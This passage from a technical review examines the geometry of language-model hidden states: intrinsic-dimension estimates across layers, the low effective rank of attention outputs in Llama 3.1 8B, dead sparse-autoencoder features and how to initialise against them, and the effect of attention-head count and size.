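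Both results can be true. The first token's very long hidden-state vector, which causes the compression valleys in Pythia and Llama, can supply much of the variance in the middle layers. But it has almost no effect on TwoNN, because such a distant point is rarely the nearest neighbour of another point. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't mention leaving out first tokens, and centring doesn't remove the influence of those tokens. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, measured only the last token of each extract.

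Measurements by Schulte and Rügamer support this explanation. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia-6.9B, kept only the hidden states of each prompt's last token, centred them, and computed the entropy of the variances. This entropy, a linear measure of spread, rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much like the Gride estimate, so the hidden states were most spread out in the middle of the network.

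Results also differ on how dimension changes during training. In Pythia-2.8B and several other models, Razzhigaev and colleagues averaged the TwoNN estimate over all layers and found that it rose early in training and then declined. In Pythia-6.9B, Cheng and colleagues found that the estimated dimension grew in every layer up to the final training step. The two groups used different tokens and neighbourhood sizes, so it is unclear whether the models themselves differ.

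### Wider models, more principal components

Hidden states with a low local dimension can still need many principal components to reproduce them. Lee (not the Lee of the GPT-2 study), Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) measured both quantities in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*. They generated 17-word sentences from a template with 50 possible words for each slot and ran them through Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The TwoNN estimate was in the tens and hardly changed with the model's width, while the number of principal components needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance grew almost in proportion to the width and reached the thousands.

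Clusters can produce both a low TwoNN estimate and a large number of principal components. For example, the points could form 1,000 small, flat patches, each 10-dimensional and tilted in its own direction. A point's two nearest neighbours would lie in the same patch, so TwoNN would give about 10. Together, the patches could extend in up to 10,000 directions, far more than the space has, so a wider space would allow more principal components. The 99 per cent threshold also raises the number of components, because reaching it means including many directions with very little variance.

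The local dimension depends somewhat on model size. Cheng and colleagues found that its peak was higher in Pythia-6.9B than in Pythia-2.8B, and slightly higher still in Pythia-12B, although it did not increase in proportion to the model's width.

Lee and colleagues also varied how freely the words in their sentences could combine. In one version they chose each word independently. In others they tied neighbouring words in groups of two, three or four, which reduced the number of free choices per sentence from 12 to as few as 3. Fewer choices lowered both the local dimension and the number of components. Shuffling the words within each sentence also lowered the local dimension, but it raised the number of components.

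They conclude that the local dimension reflects meaning and the linear dimension reflects surface form. In support, they found that the number of components correlated strongly with the size of the compressed text file in most models, while the local dimension did not. But shuffling also changed which words the measured tokens represent, and this can affect the estimate regardless of meaning.

### Many occurrences of one word

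Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, isolated this effect. They took passages of four Wikipedia sentences, cut each off at a noun in the last sentence, and measured the hidden state of that noun. Every dataset had 10,000 passages, but the number of different final nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000. They mainly used Qwen3-8B and checked the results on seven other models.

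Occurrences of the same noun tend to lie close together. If a dataset has $N$ passages and $n$ nouns, each noun occurs $m = N/n$ times. As long as the farthest neighbour used, number $k$, is below $m$, the whole neighbourhood can consist of one noun. The estimate then describes how that noun's hidden state varies with its context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime. When even the nearer neighbour used, number $k/2$, is $m$ or higher, both must belong to other nouns. In this global regime, the estimate describes how different nouns are arranged. The change begins at

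$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

or at about 78 nouns for 10,000 passages and $k = 128$. Curves for neighbourhoods of 16 to 512 points nearly coincided when plotted against $k/m$. The clustering was almost perfect in the early and middle layers. In the last layers, the share of same-noun neighbours fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied datasets.

In the local regime, datasets with fewer nouns had a higher dimension. In the global regime, the dimension rose with the number of nouns until it levelled off. The number of words sampled can therefore reverse a comparison between parts of speech. Nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions when the data contained over 2,600 nouns and about 43 prepositions, but prepositions had the higher dimension with 25 words of each kind and 400 occurrences per word.

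The middle-layer peak appeared in both regimes, so vocabulary alone can't explain it. A sharp second peak in the last layers appeared only at the transition. Osman and colleagues consider it an artefact because, as the clusters loosen, the neighbourhood increasingly includes other words. The late peak that Cheng and colleagues found could have the same cause. In natural text, a comma may end hundreds of extracts and a rare word only one, so any fixed neighbourhood size mixes the two regimes.

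The same effect complicates Lee and colleagues' shuffling result. Their intact sentences all end with a noun for a job, so 10,000 sentences contain about 200 examples of each final word. A shuffled sentence can end with any of its words, so most final words have only a dozen or so examples. TwoNN stays in the local regime in both cases, where fewer examples per word lower its estimate. More varied final words could also add principal components, so both changes might occur even if meaning played no part. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting both the intact and shuffled versions of their corpora at arbitrary points, which gives the final words the same frequencies in both.

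### Why the true dimension cannot rise

The local regime also shows that these numbers are not true dimensions, since the dimension of a cloud does not depend on the number of points sampled from it. Schulte and Rügamer make this objection much more generally.

They first tested TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator on 5,000 points spread evenly through balls of known dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the shortfall grew drastically as the true dimension increased, because 5,000 points are far too few to provide close neighbours in a high-dimensional ball. A rough calculation for this sample size gives an estimate of just over 30 when the true dimension is 50, and about 200 when it is 1,000.

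This bias alone would not lower an estimate from thousands of dimensions to 20, because an evenly filled ball with an estimate of 20 has fewer than 30 dimensions. But hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, which lowers the estimates further. Researchers have usually treated the estimates as lower bounds and compared only the shapes of the profiles.

Schulte and Rügamer argue that even the shapes are misleading. All the estimators in this section aim at the pointwise dimension, the rate at which the probability of landing within a distance $r$ of a point $x$ shrinks as $r$ goes to zero:

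$$d(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\ln P(\text{within } r \text{ of } x)}{\ln r}$$

If a layer is Lipschitz, meaning that it never stretches a distance by more than some factor $L$, then every point within $r$ of $x$ lands within $Lr$ of the output $f(x)$. The ball of radius $Lr$ around the output must therefore have at least as much probability as the ball of radius $r$ around the input. If the input probability shrinks like $r^d$ as $r$ goes to zero, the output probability cannot shrink faster, because the constant $L$ does not change the exponent. The dimension therefore cannot rise from one layer to the next, though it can fall, for instance if the layer flattens a direction.

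Linear maps, the usual activation functions and normalisation layers are all Lipschitz. Ordinary self-attention is Lipschitz only on bounded inputs, but that is enough for the argument. Lipschitz layers cannot raise the true dimension of the data, even when the data lie on several separate surfaces, so a measured rise must come from something else. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the profiles do not indicate the true dimension at all. In ResNet-34, an image network, the estimates rose across layers even for photographs of a single category.

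### A last token that gathers information from other positions

The argument is convincing for image networks like ResNet-34, where the measured vector contains the whole layer, but it has a gap when applied to the last token of a text. The theorem requires each layer's output to be a function of only the input whose dimension is measured, and the last token's hidden state also depends on the previous layer's states for all the earlier tokens. Schulte and Rügamer describe this dependence but still treat the early rise in Llama, Mistral and Pythia as a violation of the theorem.

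Osman and colleagues' single-noun dataset is a clear counterexample. All 10,000 passages end with the same word, and Qwen3-8B adds no position vector to its embeddings, so the last token always starts from the same point. After the first attention layer, its hidden states differ because the contexts differ. If the contexts could vary continuously in five independent ways, the last token's dimension could rise from zero to five without contradicting any theorem. The same applies to the vision transformers that Schulte and Rügamer tested, because the summary token they measured starts out identical for every image.

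The theorem does apply to the hidden states of all positions joined into one long vector. The dimension of that vector cannot rise with depth, and the last token's dimension cannot exceed the joined vector's dimension at the input. With 20 tokens of 4,096 coordinates each, this limit is high enough to allow a real rise in the last token's dimension.

Schulte and Rügamer treat discrete text separately. A vocabulary is finite, so the possible prompts can be listed, and each produces one hidden state per position and layer. A set of points that can be listed has dimension zero, so the true dimension of a language model's hidden states is zero in every layer. This argument has no gap because it takes the whole prompt as the input. Since the true dimension cannot rise or fall, the profiles must describe the hidden states at the distances between sampled neighbours.

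At such distances, a Lipschitz layer can easily raise the estimate. For example, 1,000 points on a strip 1 unit long and 0.00001 units wide are typically about 0.0005 units from their nearest neighbours. That is far more than the strip's width, so TwoNN gives about 1. A layer that multiplies the width by 100,000 turns the strip into a square and raises the estimate to 2, although the true dimension is 2 before and after. This supports Schulte and Rügamer's main conclusion for language models as well, even though their theorem doesn't cover the last token by itself.

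### What makes the estimate rise

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for the cause of the measured rise. In the early layers of the three language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, so their ratios moved towards one. The width is the same in every layer, so it can't be the cause. The average cosine similarity between prompts also hardly changed, staying at about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia, but the length of the hidden states grew along with the distances.

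To raise the estimated dimension, the layers have to add something that makes the distances between hidden states more equal. Making the hidden states longer is not enough, because the estimators ignore a uniform change of scale. For example, suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.1, for which the TwoNN formula gives a dimension of about 10. If a layer adds a vector of the same length to every hidden state, and the added vectors are at right angles to each other and to the original hidden states, every squared distance grows by the same amount. If that amount is 3, the distances become 2 and about 2.05, and the formula gives about 39. Attention could have this effect by adding different information from each context.

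Such additions also spread variance over more directions, which fits the close match between the Gride estimates and the entropy of the variances. Schulte and Rügamer found this match in image networks too. They propose that the profiles show how evenly variance is spread over linear directions in each layer.

This is a plausible account of the depth profile, but the evidence for it is only that the curves are similar. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that it is incomplete, because the local and linear counts diverged as models became wider and when the words were shuffled. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since a count with a 99 per cent threshold includes many directions with little variance, which barely affect the entropy. Measuring the entropy on Lee and colleagues' sentences, with the same final words in the original and shuffled versions, would help to settle this.

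### Where the profiles remain useful

The profiles can still help to choose a layer when there are no labelled examples. Valeriani and colleagues recommend the low point after the first peak, while in Cheng and colleagues' tests most probes already worked well within the peak, so it makes sense to try the layers from the peak to the following low point first. For most of the models with about 7 billion parameters, these layers start around a third of the way through the model. A small set of labelled examples is a better guide where available, because Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic results show that the best layers don't always follow the peak.

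Lee and colleagues found that, during the training of three Pythia models, the estimated dimension dropped sharply before about step 1,000 and then shifted between layers, just as scores on language tasks began to improve. The first token's very large hidden state and the attention sinks also appear in Pythia by about that step, so the timing does not show which change led to the improvement. A later section covers using these profiles to detect malicious prompts.

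Datasets should be compared using the same number of samples, the same neighbourhood size and a similar mix of final words. Osman and colleagues suggest checking what share of each token's neighbours are occurrences of the same word. Schulte and Rügamer recommend reporting an entropy measure alongside the estimate. Without an entropy measure, readers can easily mistake a dimension of 20 for the number of directions that a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder has to handle, which can be in the thousands.

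## Llama-3.1-8B: attention heads that write into overlapping directions

Wang and colleagues measured what the attention and MLP blocks each add to the residual stream. In the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, the attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60 per cent of the width, compared with about 90 per cent for the MLP outputs and the residual stream. Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs also have far more dead features, and Wang and colleagues argue that the low rank is a major reason.

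### From 32 heads to one output

Each of the 32 heads in a Llama 3.1 8B layer produces 128 numbers per token. Side by side, these make a vector $z$ of 4,096 numbers, which is the model's full width. The output matrix $W^O$ has 4,096 rows, 128 for each head, and the attention output is

$$o = zW^O = z_1W^O_1 + z_2W^O_2 + \dots + z_{32}W^O_{32}$$

where $z_i$ holds the numbers from head $i$ and $W^O_i$ is that head's slice of the matrix. Each head can write only combinations of the 128 rows in its slice, so if slices share directions, the combined dimension falls below 4,096.

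Partial overlap lowers the effective rank without lowering the exact rank. Suppose two heads each write along a single direction, their outputs are independent with variance 1, and the angle between the directions is $\theta$. The sum of their outputs has variances $1+\cos\theta$ and $1-\cos\theta$ along its principal axes. The effective rank is 2 at 90 degrees, 1.93 at 60 degrees and 1.32 at 10 degrees, but the exact rank stays at 2 until the directions coincide.

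Unequal strength also lowers the effective rank. If the two heads write at right angles but one writes ten times as strongly as the other, the effective rank is 1.36, so a low effective rank does not prove that the heads overlap.

### Measurements in seven models

Wang and colleagues mainly used layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, counting from zero, and SlimPajama, a large English collection of web text, code and scientific papers. They centred the 10 million vectors of each type and excluded any whose length was more than five standard deviations from the average. Five separate samples of attention outputs gave an effective rank of 2,523 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so sampling noise is negligible.

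The table shows the middle layer's effective rank as a share of the width. The text is from SlimPajama unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Model | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | about 90% | 88% |
| GPT-2 | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 58% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 58% | 87% | 77% |
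| Qwen3-8B, code | 59% | 85% | 49% |

Gemma 2 9B gave the same overall result. Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row, but the residual stream is not always close to full rank. In Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen3-8B on code, its effective rank is lower than that of the attention output. This may be because the length filter missed some tokens with extremely long vectors. If more than about one token in 26 has such a vector, those tokens raise the standard deviation so much that a cutoff of five standard deviations no longer excludes them.

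A second test measured how many dimensions the model's predictions depend on. Wang and colleagues replaced an activation with its projection onto its top $n$ principal directions and computed

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_n}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L_n$ is the model's prediction loss with $n$ directions kept and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. To recover 99 per cent of the loss, attention outputs needed 39.1 per cent of their dimensions, MLP outputs 95.3 per cent and the residual stream 96.9 per cent. The comparison between the two blocks is the fairer one. Zeroing the residual stream wipes out everything the model has computed up to that layer, so the last 1 per cent of that damage is probably much larger than the last 1 per cent for a single block.

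### The heads' share and the output matrix's share

To find out where the low rank comes from, Wang and colleagues split the variance of the attention output along any direction $e$ of length one:

$$\mathrm{Var}(o\cdot e) = \mathrm{Var}(z\cdot \hat v)\;\|v\|^2, \qquad v = W^O e,\quad \hat v = v/\|v\|$$

The variance of the attention output along $e$ depends on how much the heads' outputs vary along the one combination that feeds into $e$, and on how strongly the output matrix passes that combination on, which $\|v\|$ measures. If the heads' outputs have a variance of 4 along that combination and $\|v\|$ is 0.1, the attention output has a variance of only $0.1^2 \times 4 = 0.04$ along $e$.

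For the directions with the most variance, the spectrum of the attention output closely followed the heads' contribution. For the directions with the least variance, the spectrum declined mainly because the output matrix shrinks what the heads send towards them. The output matrix therefore lowers the effective rank further than the heads alone do.

Any square matrix would produce some of this. Two randomly placed 128-dimensional slices of a 4,096-dimensional space share about 4 dimensions on average. Each head has 31 others in its layer, so its overlaps with them add up to about 124 dimensions. If the heads' numbers varied equally in every direction and the output matrix were random, the effective rank would be about 80 per cent of the width. The same calculation gives about 96 per cent for the MLP's output matrix, which maps 14,336 numbers to 4,096. The shapes of the two matrices could explain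 about half of the gap between attention and MLP outputs, and training or the heads themselves must account for the rest.

In the February 2026 preprint, Wang and colleagues offered overlap between heads as an intuitive explanation for the low rank. In the abstract of the version published at ICML, they state that the low rank arises from this overlap. The decomposition doesn't establish that, because it would look much the same if some heads wrote more weakly than others.

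A direct test has to compare the slices. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, count the dimensions that two heads share as

$$\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two subspaces, taken one pair of best-matching directions at a time. For random subspaces, the expected value is the squared head size divided by the width, or 5.3 in the smallest GPT-2. The overlaps between output slices in that model are distributed clearly differently from chance. But the comparison includes heads from different layers, and the statistic measures how different the distributions are without showing whether trained heads overlap more or less.

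Other evidence is mixed. *Flag Varieties* (2026) reports much more overlap than chance between the query subspaces of heads in trained transformers, but those are directions that heads read from. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) finds that heads in one layer that attend to the previous token largely write to different subspaces. For Llama 3.1 8B, the missing measurement is the overlap between every pair of output slices in a layer, compared with the 4 dimensions expected by chance.

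*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) provides partial support from a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The model's queries, keys and values have a low stable rank in every layer. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so one dominant direction is enough to make it low. Queries, keys and values are inputs to the attention average, so their stable rank is only weak evidence of how many directions the output uses.

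### How 90 per cent fits with one dominant direction

The same hidden states can have 90 per cent of full rank in the residual stream and still have most of their variance in a single direction and a local dimension of about 20, as described in the earlier sections.

Suppose one direction of a 4,096-dimensional cloud of points holds half the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. The dominant direction has 4,095 times the variance of each of the others, but only 64 times the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues compute effective rank from standard deviations, so it is about 3,900 here, or 95 per cent of the width, while the participation ratio is 4. If the dominant direction held 90 per cent of the variance, the effective rank would still be 83 per cent of the width.

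A low local dimension is compatible with both, because it describes the neighbourhood of each point and not the whole cloud. The coiled thread from the first section has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but it could still have full effective rank if it wound evenly through every direction.

The choice of tokens and the treatment of the mean can change the result even more. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) reports an effective rank of 4.21 at layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2, while Wang and colleagues found 656 in the middle layer of the same model. The tokens in the first study had an average cosine similarity of 0.61. A shared mean left in the data, a first token with a very large norm, or a short text could each have lowered that study's effective rank.

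A low-rank attention output also doesn't have to lower the rank of the residual stream. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured effective rank for single prompts at the bottleneck layers of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The rank rose by about 5 per cent after attention and fell by about 7 per cent after the MLP. If the stream is already concentrated, adding an output spread over 60 per cent of the directions can make it less concentrated. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz saw the rank fall after attention layers in Jamba2, but they pooled tokens from many texts.

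### Why dictionary entries die

In Wang and colleagues' sparse autoencoders, an entry's score is its dot product with the activation. An entry that never makes the top $k$ is called dead. It receives no gradient, so it cannot move towards a more useful direction. Dead entries also occur in autoencoders trained on activations other than attention outputs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites one autoencoder with 34 million entries, about 65 per cent of them dead, and another with 16 million, only 7 per cent of them dead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists poor starting weights and too strong a penalty on active features among the causes.

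In 4,096 dimensions, randomly placed entries cannot literally miss the part of the space that the activations occupy, although this is the usual explanation for attention outputs. If activations filled 60 per cent of the directions evenly, nearly every random entry would have about 60 per cent of its squared length inside the active part, so none would start with much of an advantage.

Unequal variance does create an advantage. The score of an entry with encoder vector $w$ varies across tokens with variance $w^\top\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Between random entries of equal length, this variance differs by a typical fraction of

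$$\sqrt{2/PR}$$

where $PR$ is the participation ratio. For a participation ratio of 1,000, that is about 4 per cent. For a ratio of 4 it is about 70 per cent, so some entries score far higher than others on many tokens and take most of the places in the top $k$.

During training, the outside part of an entry adds error whenever the entry is active, because there is almost nothing to reconstruct in those directions. Training can reduce this error by lowering the entry's scores, which may drop the entry out of the top $k$ permanently. This is a plausible cause of dead features, but Wang and colleagues did not test it and describe the causal mechanism as unresolved.

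### The correlation with rank

The first evidence comes from Llama Scope, a public set of autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, about 50 of which are active per token. Autoencoders trained on activations with a low effective rank had more dead features. Those activations were the attention outputs of all layers and the MLP outputs of the last two.

They then trained their own autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active entries. The table gives the share of dead features among 32,768 entries.

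| Activation | Effective rank | 32 active | 64 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |

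Attention outputs are consistently worse, but effective rank predicts little within each type of activation, so something else must matter too. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 differ in effective rank by less than 1 per cent, yet with 32 active entries, 46 per cent of features die in one and 0.3 per cent in the other. With 128 active entries, layer 23's attention output has more dead features than layer 15's despite its higher rank.

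### Starting entries in the active subspace

Wang and colleagues' remedy, active subspace initialisation, changes only the starting weights. They centre a batch of activations, find its top 768 principal directions, and project every randomly drawn dictionary entry onto the subspace they span. Each entry's encoder vector starts as a copy of the projected entry. Entries can move out of the subspace during training. Using anywhere from 256 to 2,048 directions worked about as well.

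At layer 15, with 32,768 features and 50 active, the new start cut the average number of dead features from 16,144 to 4 and the normalised reconstruction error from 0.334 to 0.317. The standard remedy, an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error, reduced them to 55 and the error to 0.322. At layer 7, the new start left 5,308 dead features, against 98 with the auxiliary loss, but still had the lower error, so reviving features evidently doesn't guarantee that they contribute much.

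With a million entries, the fall in dead features from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent also depended on a change of optimiser. At that size, the new initialisation alone still left many dead features, more than the auxiliary loss did, so Wang and colleagues also replaced Adam, the usual optimiser, with SparseAdam. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients for each weight. While an entry is inactive, this average becomes outdated, and if the entry then activates once, the resulting update can be large enough to switch it off permanently. SparseAdam updates the averages only for entries that received a gradient.

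The method brought little benefit on the residual stream of layer 15. It also failed under a common training schedule that starts with many active entries and gradually reduces the number, because the entries drifted out of the active subspace early on. For such schedules, Wang and colleagues recommend training on the leading principal components first and switching to the full space once fewer entries are active.

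### Low rank or a shared mean

As a control, Wang and colleagues projected the entries onto random subspaces of the same size, which made every measure worse. This result shows that the choice of directions matters, and it is stronger evidence than the correlation. It still doesn't show that low rank causes dead features, because the new initialization may also correct a different problem.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace many dead features to the mean of the activations. An entry's score is the sum of a constant, $w\cdot\mu$, and a part that varies with the token. If the mean is large, entries that point away from it have negative scores on every token, and the few entries most closely aligned with it win every time. The severity depends on

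$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\|\sigma\|^2$ is the total variance. This is the same information as average cosine similarity, which is roughly $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$. With 8,192 entries and 64 active, their formula for the share of entries that are dead before training begins is

$$\Phi\left(2.42 - \frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\gamma = 5$, or an average cosine of about 0.96, that is 94 per cent. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of entries that never reached the top $k$. Subtracting the mean removed nearly all of these deaths.

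The mean could also explain part of Wang and colleagues' result. Their autoencoders start with all biases at zero and appear to take uncentred activations. But Wang and colleagues compute the active subspace from centred activations, so projecting the entries onto it also removes their alignment with the mean, unless the mean lies along those 768 directions. Projecting onto a random subspace doesn't help in this way, because it shrinks the mean and the variation about equally. Simon and colleagues found low values of $\gamma$ in GPT-2 and Pythia, but they studied residual streams rather than attention outputs. Training autoencoders with the usual random initialisation on centred attention outputs would show how much of the improvement comes from the mean.

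Simon and colleagues provide causal evidence that concentrated variance can cause dead features. In Evo1, a model of DNA, 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99 per cent of the variance, and 73 per cent of entries were dead at the start even after centring. When they gradually equalised the variances while keeping the principal directions fixed, the share of dead entries fell steadily to zero. Active subspace initialisation hardly helped in Evo1, because the subspace still had one dominant direction.

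Evo1, however, is a far more extreme case than Llama's attention outputs. After centring, large numbers of entries died only in layers with an effective rank below about 2 per cent of the width. Simon and colleagues compute effective rank from variances, after layer normalisation, so their percentages run lower than those of Wang and colleagues. They also counted dead entries before training, whereas Wang and colleagues counted them afterwards, so low rank may still kill entries in attention outputs more slowly, during training.

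### Whether the revived entries are interpretable

Wang and colleagues compared 50 features from an autoencoder with the new initialization and 50 from an ordinary one. A rater who didn't know which autoencoder each feature came from scored how consistent a pattern it responded to, from 1 to 5. Features from the new autoencoder averaged 3.54, and 31 of them scored 4 or 5. Features from the ordinary one averaged 3.52, and 30 scored 4 or 5. With samples this small, the test could easily miss a true difference of 15 percentage points in the share of features scoring 4 or 5.

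The new initialization roughly doubled the number of live features at this dictionary size. If the equal scores hold up, a similar share of them are interpretable, so it produced many more interpretable features in total. The test doesn't show whether these are new, though, since some could be near-duplicates of features the ordinary autoencoder had already found.

Initializing an autoencoder inside a subspace could also make it miss features elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found hardly any features close to the low-variance directions with or without this initialization, and the reconstruction error there was nearly the same (0.00334 with it, 0.00350 without). But learning directions with so little variance would barely reduce an autoencoder's training loss, so both versions could be missing the same features.

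Evidence from a protein model is more direct, although it concerns centring. Simon and colleagues checked autoencoders for the protein model ESM3 against 187 known biological concepts. In autoencoders with 8,192 entries, centring raised the number of concepts well matched by at least one feature from 73 to 127. A centred autoencoder with 2,048 entries matched 100, more than the uncentred one four times its size. Preventing dead features can therefore help an autoencoder find concepts it would otherwise miss, but no comparable count exists for the attention outputs of a language model.

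## Models built with different numbers of attention heads

The heads in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B may write into overlapping directions, so changing the number of heads might change how concentrated a model's hidden states are. None of the studies in this section tested this directly. They varied the number of heads and measured accuracy, approximation error, weight matrices or attention outputs, but not the correlation dimension, effective rank or anisotropy of a trained model's hidden states. The three GPT-2 models in Lee's study of correlation dimension have 12, 16 and 20 heads, but they also differ in width and depth.

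A designer can add heads in two ways. The standard design divides a fixed width $d$ between the heads, so doubling the number of heads halves the size of each and leaves the number of parameters unchanged. The other design keeps the head size $k$ fixed, so each extra head adds $4dk$ parameters for its query, key, value and output matrices.

### Splitting a fixed width

*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) compares versions of BERT-large with 8, 16 and 32 heads. All had 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 336 million parameters, so the head sizes were 128, 64 and 32. On SQuAD, a test of finding the answer to a question in a passage, the F1 score (overlap with the correct answer) was 90.89 with 8 heads, 90.61 with 16 and 90.45 with 32. The score fell only slightly, but by more than the reported uncertainties of 0.08 to 0.15 points.

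They then fixed the head size at 128 in models of width 512. Going from 8 to 32 heads now raised the score from 89.6 to 90.95, but it also increased the number of parameters from 168 to 319 million, which would probably have helped anyway. Their language-modelling experiment is better controlled. All its models had a width of 256, and the standard models got larger MLP blocks to match the parameters that extra heads add when head size is fixed. The standard models got worse beyond 16 heads, while models with heads of size 32 kept improving. The harm therefore seems to come from making heads smaller, not from having more of them.

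### What a small head cannot do

Bhojanapalli and colleagues trace the harm to a limit on the attention scores. For a head of size $k$, the logarithm of the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$\ln A_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{k}} - c_i$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and the key, and $c_i$ is the constant that makes the weights of token $i$ sum to one. The matrix of dot products has rank at most $k$, and the constants can add one more. With 128 tokens and a head size of 32, the head therefore cannot produce any pattern whose logarithm has a rank above 33. Conversely, Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that a head at least as large as the number of tokens can produce every pattern of positive weights, as long as the token vectors are linearly independent.

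They recommend setting the head size to the sequence length, which was 128 for most of BERT's pre-training. Their own results give little support to that exact value. The language models did well with heads of size 32 on sequences of up to 256 tokens. And in BERT-style models with 8 heads, increasing the head size from 64 to 128 raised the SQuAD score by only 0.1 points, while going from 128 to 256 added 0.7. (Each step also added parameters.)

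A low-rank score matrix can still produce an attention matrix of full rank. Suppose the tokens lie evenly around a circle and a head of size 2 uses their positions as both queries and keys. Each token's highest score is with itself, so if the scores are large enough, every token attends almost only to itself and the attention matrix is close to the identity, which has full rank. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) cites a result that a head size of about the logarithm of the number of tokens is enough for any sparse attention pattern. The limit on score rank therefore matters mostly for patterns that spread attention over many tokens in irregular proportions, and it does not directly constrain the rank of the hidden states.

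### Many small heads against one large one

Amsel and colleagues wanted to know whether enough small heads can always replace a large one. Their test function takes a query point $y$ and several candidate points $x_i$, all on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and returns the candidate nearest to $y$. Since

$$\|x_i-y\|^2 = 2 - 2\,x_i\cdot y$$

the nearest candidate has the largest dot product with $y$. A single head of size $d$ can use these dot products as scores, and if it multiplies them by a large constant, softmax puts nearly all the weight on the right candidate. This works for any number of candidates.

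A head of size $r$ sees the candidates only through $r$ directions. For high accuracy with just two candidates, Amsel and colleagues prove that one layer needs more than

$$C\cdot 2^{\,d-(r+1)\log_2(2d/r)}$$

such heads, where $C$ is an unspecified constant. With $d = 64$ and $r = 8$, the power of two is about 270 million. With $r = 32$ it is 1/4, so this bound no longer rules anything out. For a variant of the task that adds a fixed handicap to each candidate's distance, a second theorem requires exponentially many heads, or exponentially large output weights, even when $r$ is 99 per cent of $d$.

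In the experiments, models had to find the farthest point instead of the nearest, among 16 points in 64 dimensions. One-layer transformers with heads of size 64 learned the task, but those with heads of size 32 failed, even with 128 heads. Adding layers narrowed the gap but did not close it. The published version, *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, concludes in its abstract that adding heads can severely lower accuracy on some tasks, because standard implementations make each head smaller as the number of heads grows.

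Adding layers can help in theory. With two candidates, a random head of size 1 picks the right one slightly more often than chance, and a second layer can take a majority vote over about $d^3$ such heads if extra coordinates label the candidates. But Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no fixed-size model with small heads can handle every number of candidates, no matter how many layers it has.

Points spread evenly over a sphere are the hardest case for small heads, because every direction matters equally. If the points varied along only $r$ directions, a head of size $r$ could compute their distances exactly. Concentrated hidden states could therefore reduce the disadvantage of small heads and change which head size is best. That effect is separate from any effect the number of heads has on concentration.

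### Tasks that need a certain number of heads

In 2025, another group derived a minimum number of heads from the task itself. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, study functions of the form

$$F(x_1,\dots,x_T) = F_0(z_1,\dots,z_D), \qquad z_i = \min_{t\in S_i} f_i(x_t)$$

Each $z_i$ is the lowest value of some feature $f_i$ over a set $S_i$ of at least a quarter of the $T$ positions, and $F_0$ combines these $D$ values. They call $D$ the intrinsic dimension of the task, which is different from the intrinsic dimension of a cloud of hidden states. Their simplest example is adding the largest and smallest of $T$ numbers. Each input has dimension 1 because it is a single number, but the task has dimension 2 because it combines two values.

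One head can find one minimum by putting nearly all its weight on the token that attains it. With $D$ heads, even of size 2, the number of parameters needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$ that does not depend on the length $T$. With fewer heads, at least one has to carry information about several features in the same few numbers, and the feed-forward network after it has to separate them again. For $H < D$ heads of size $k$, Yu, Bao and colleagues prove that the number of parameters grows at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^q$, with

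$$q = \frac{T/4 - H - D + 1}{(k+1)H + 1} - 1$$

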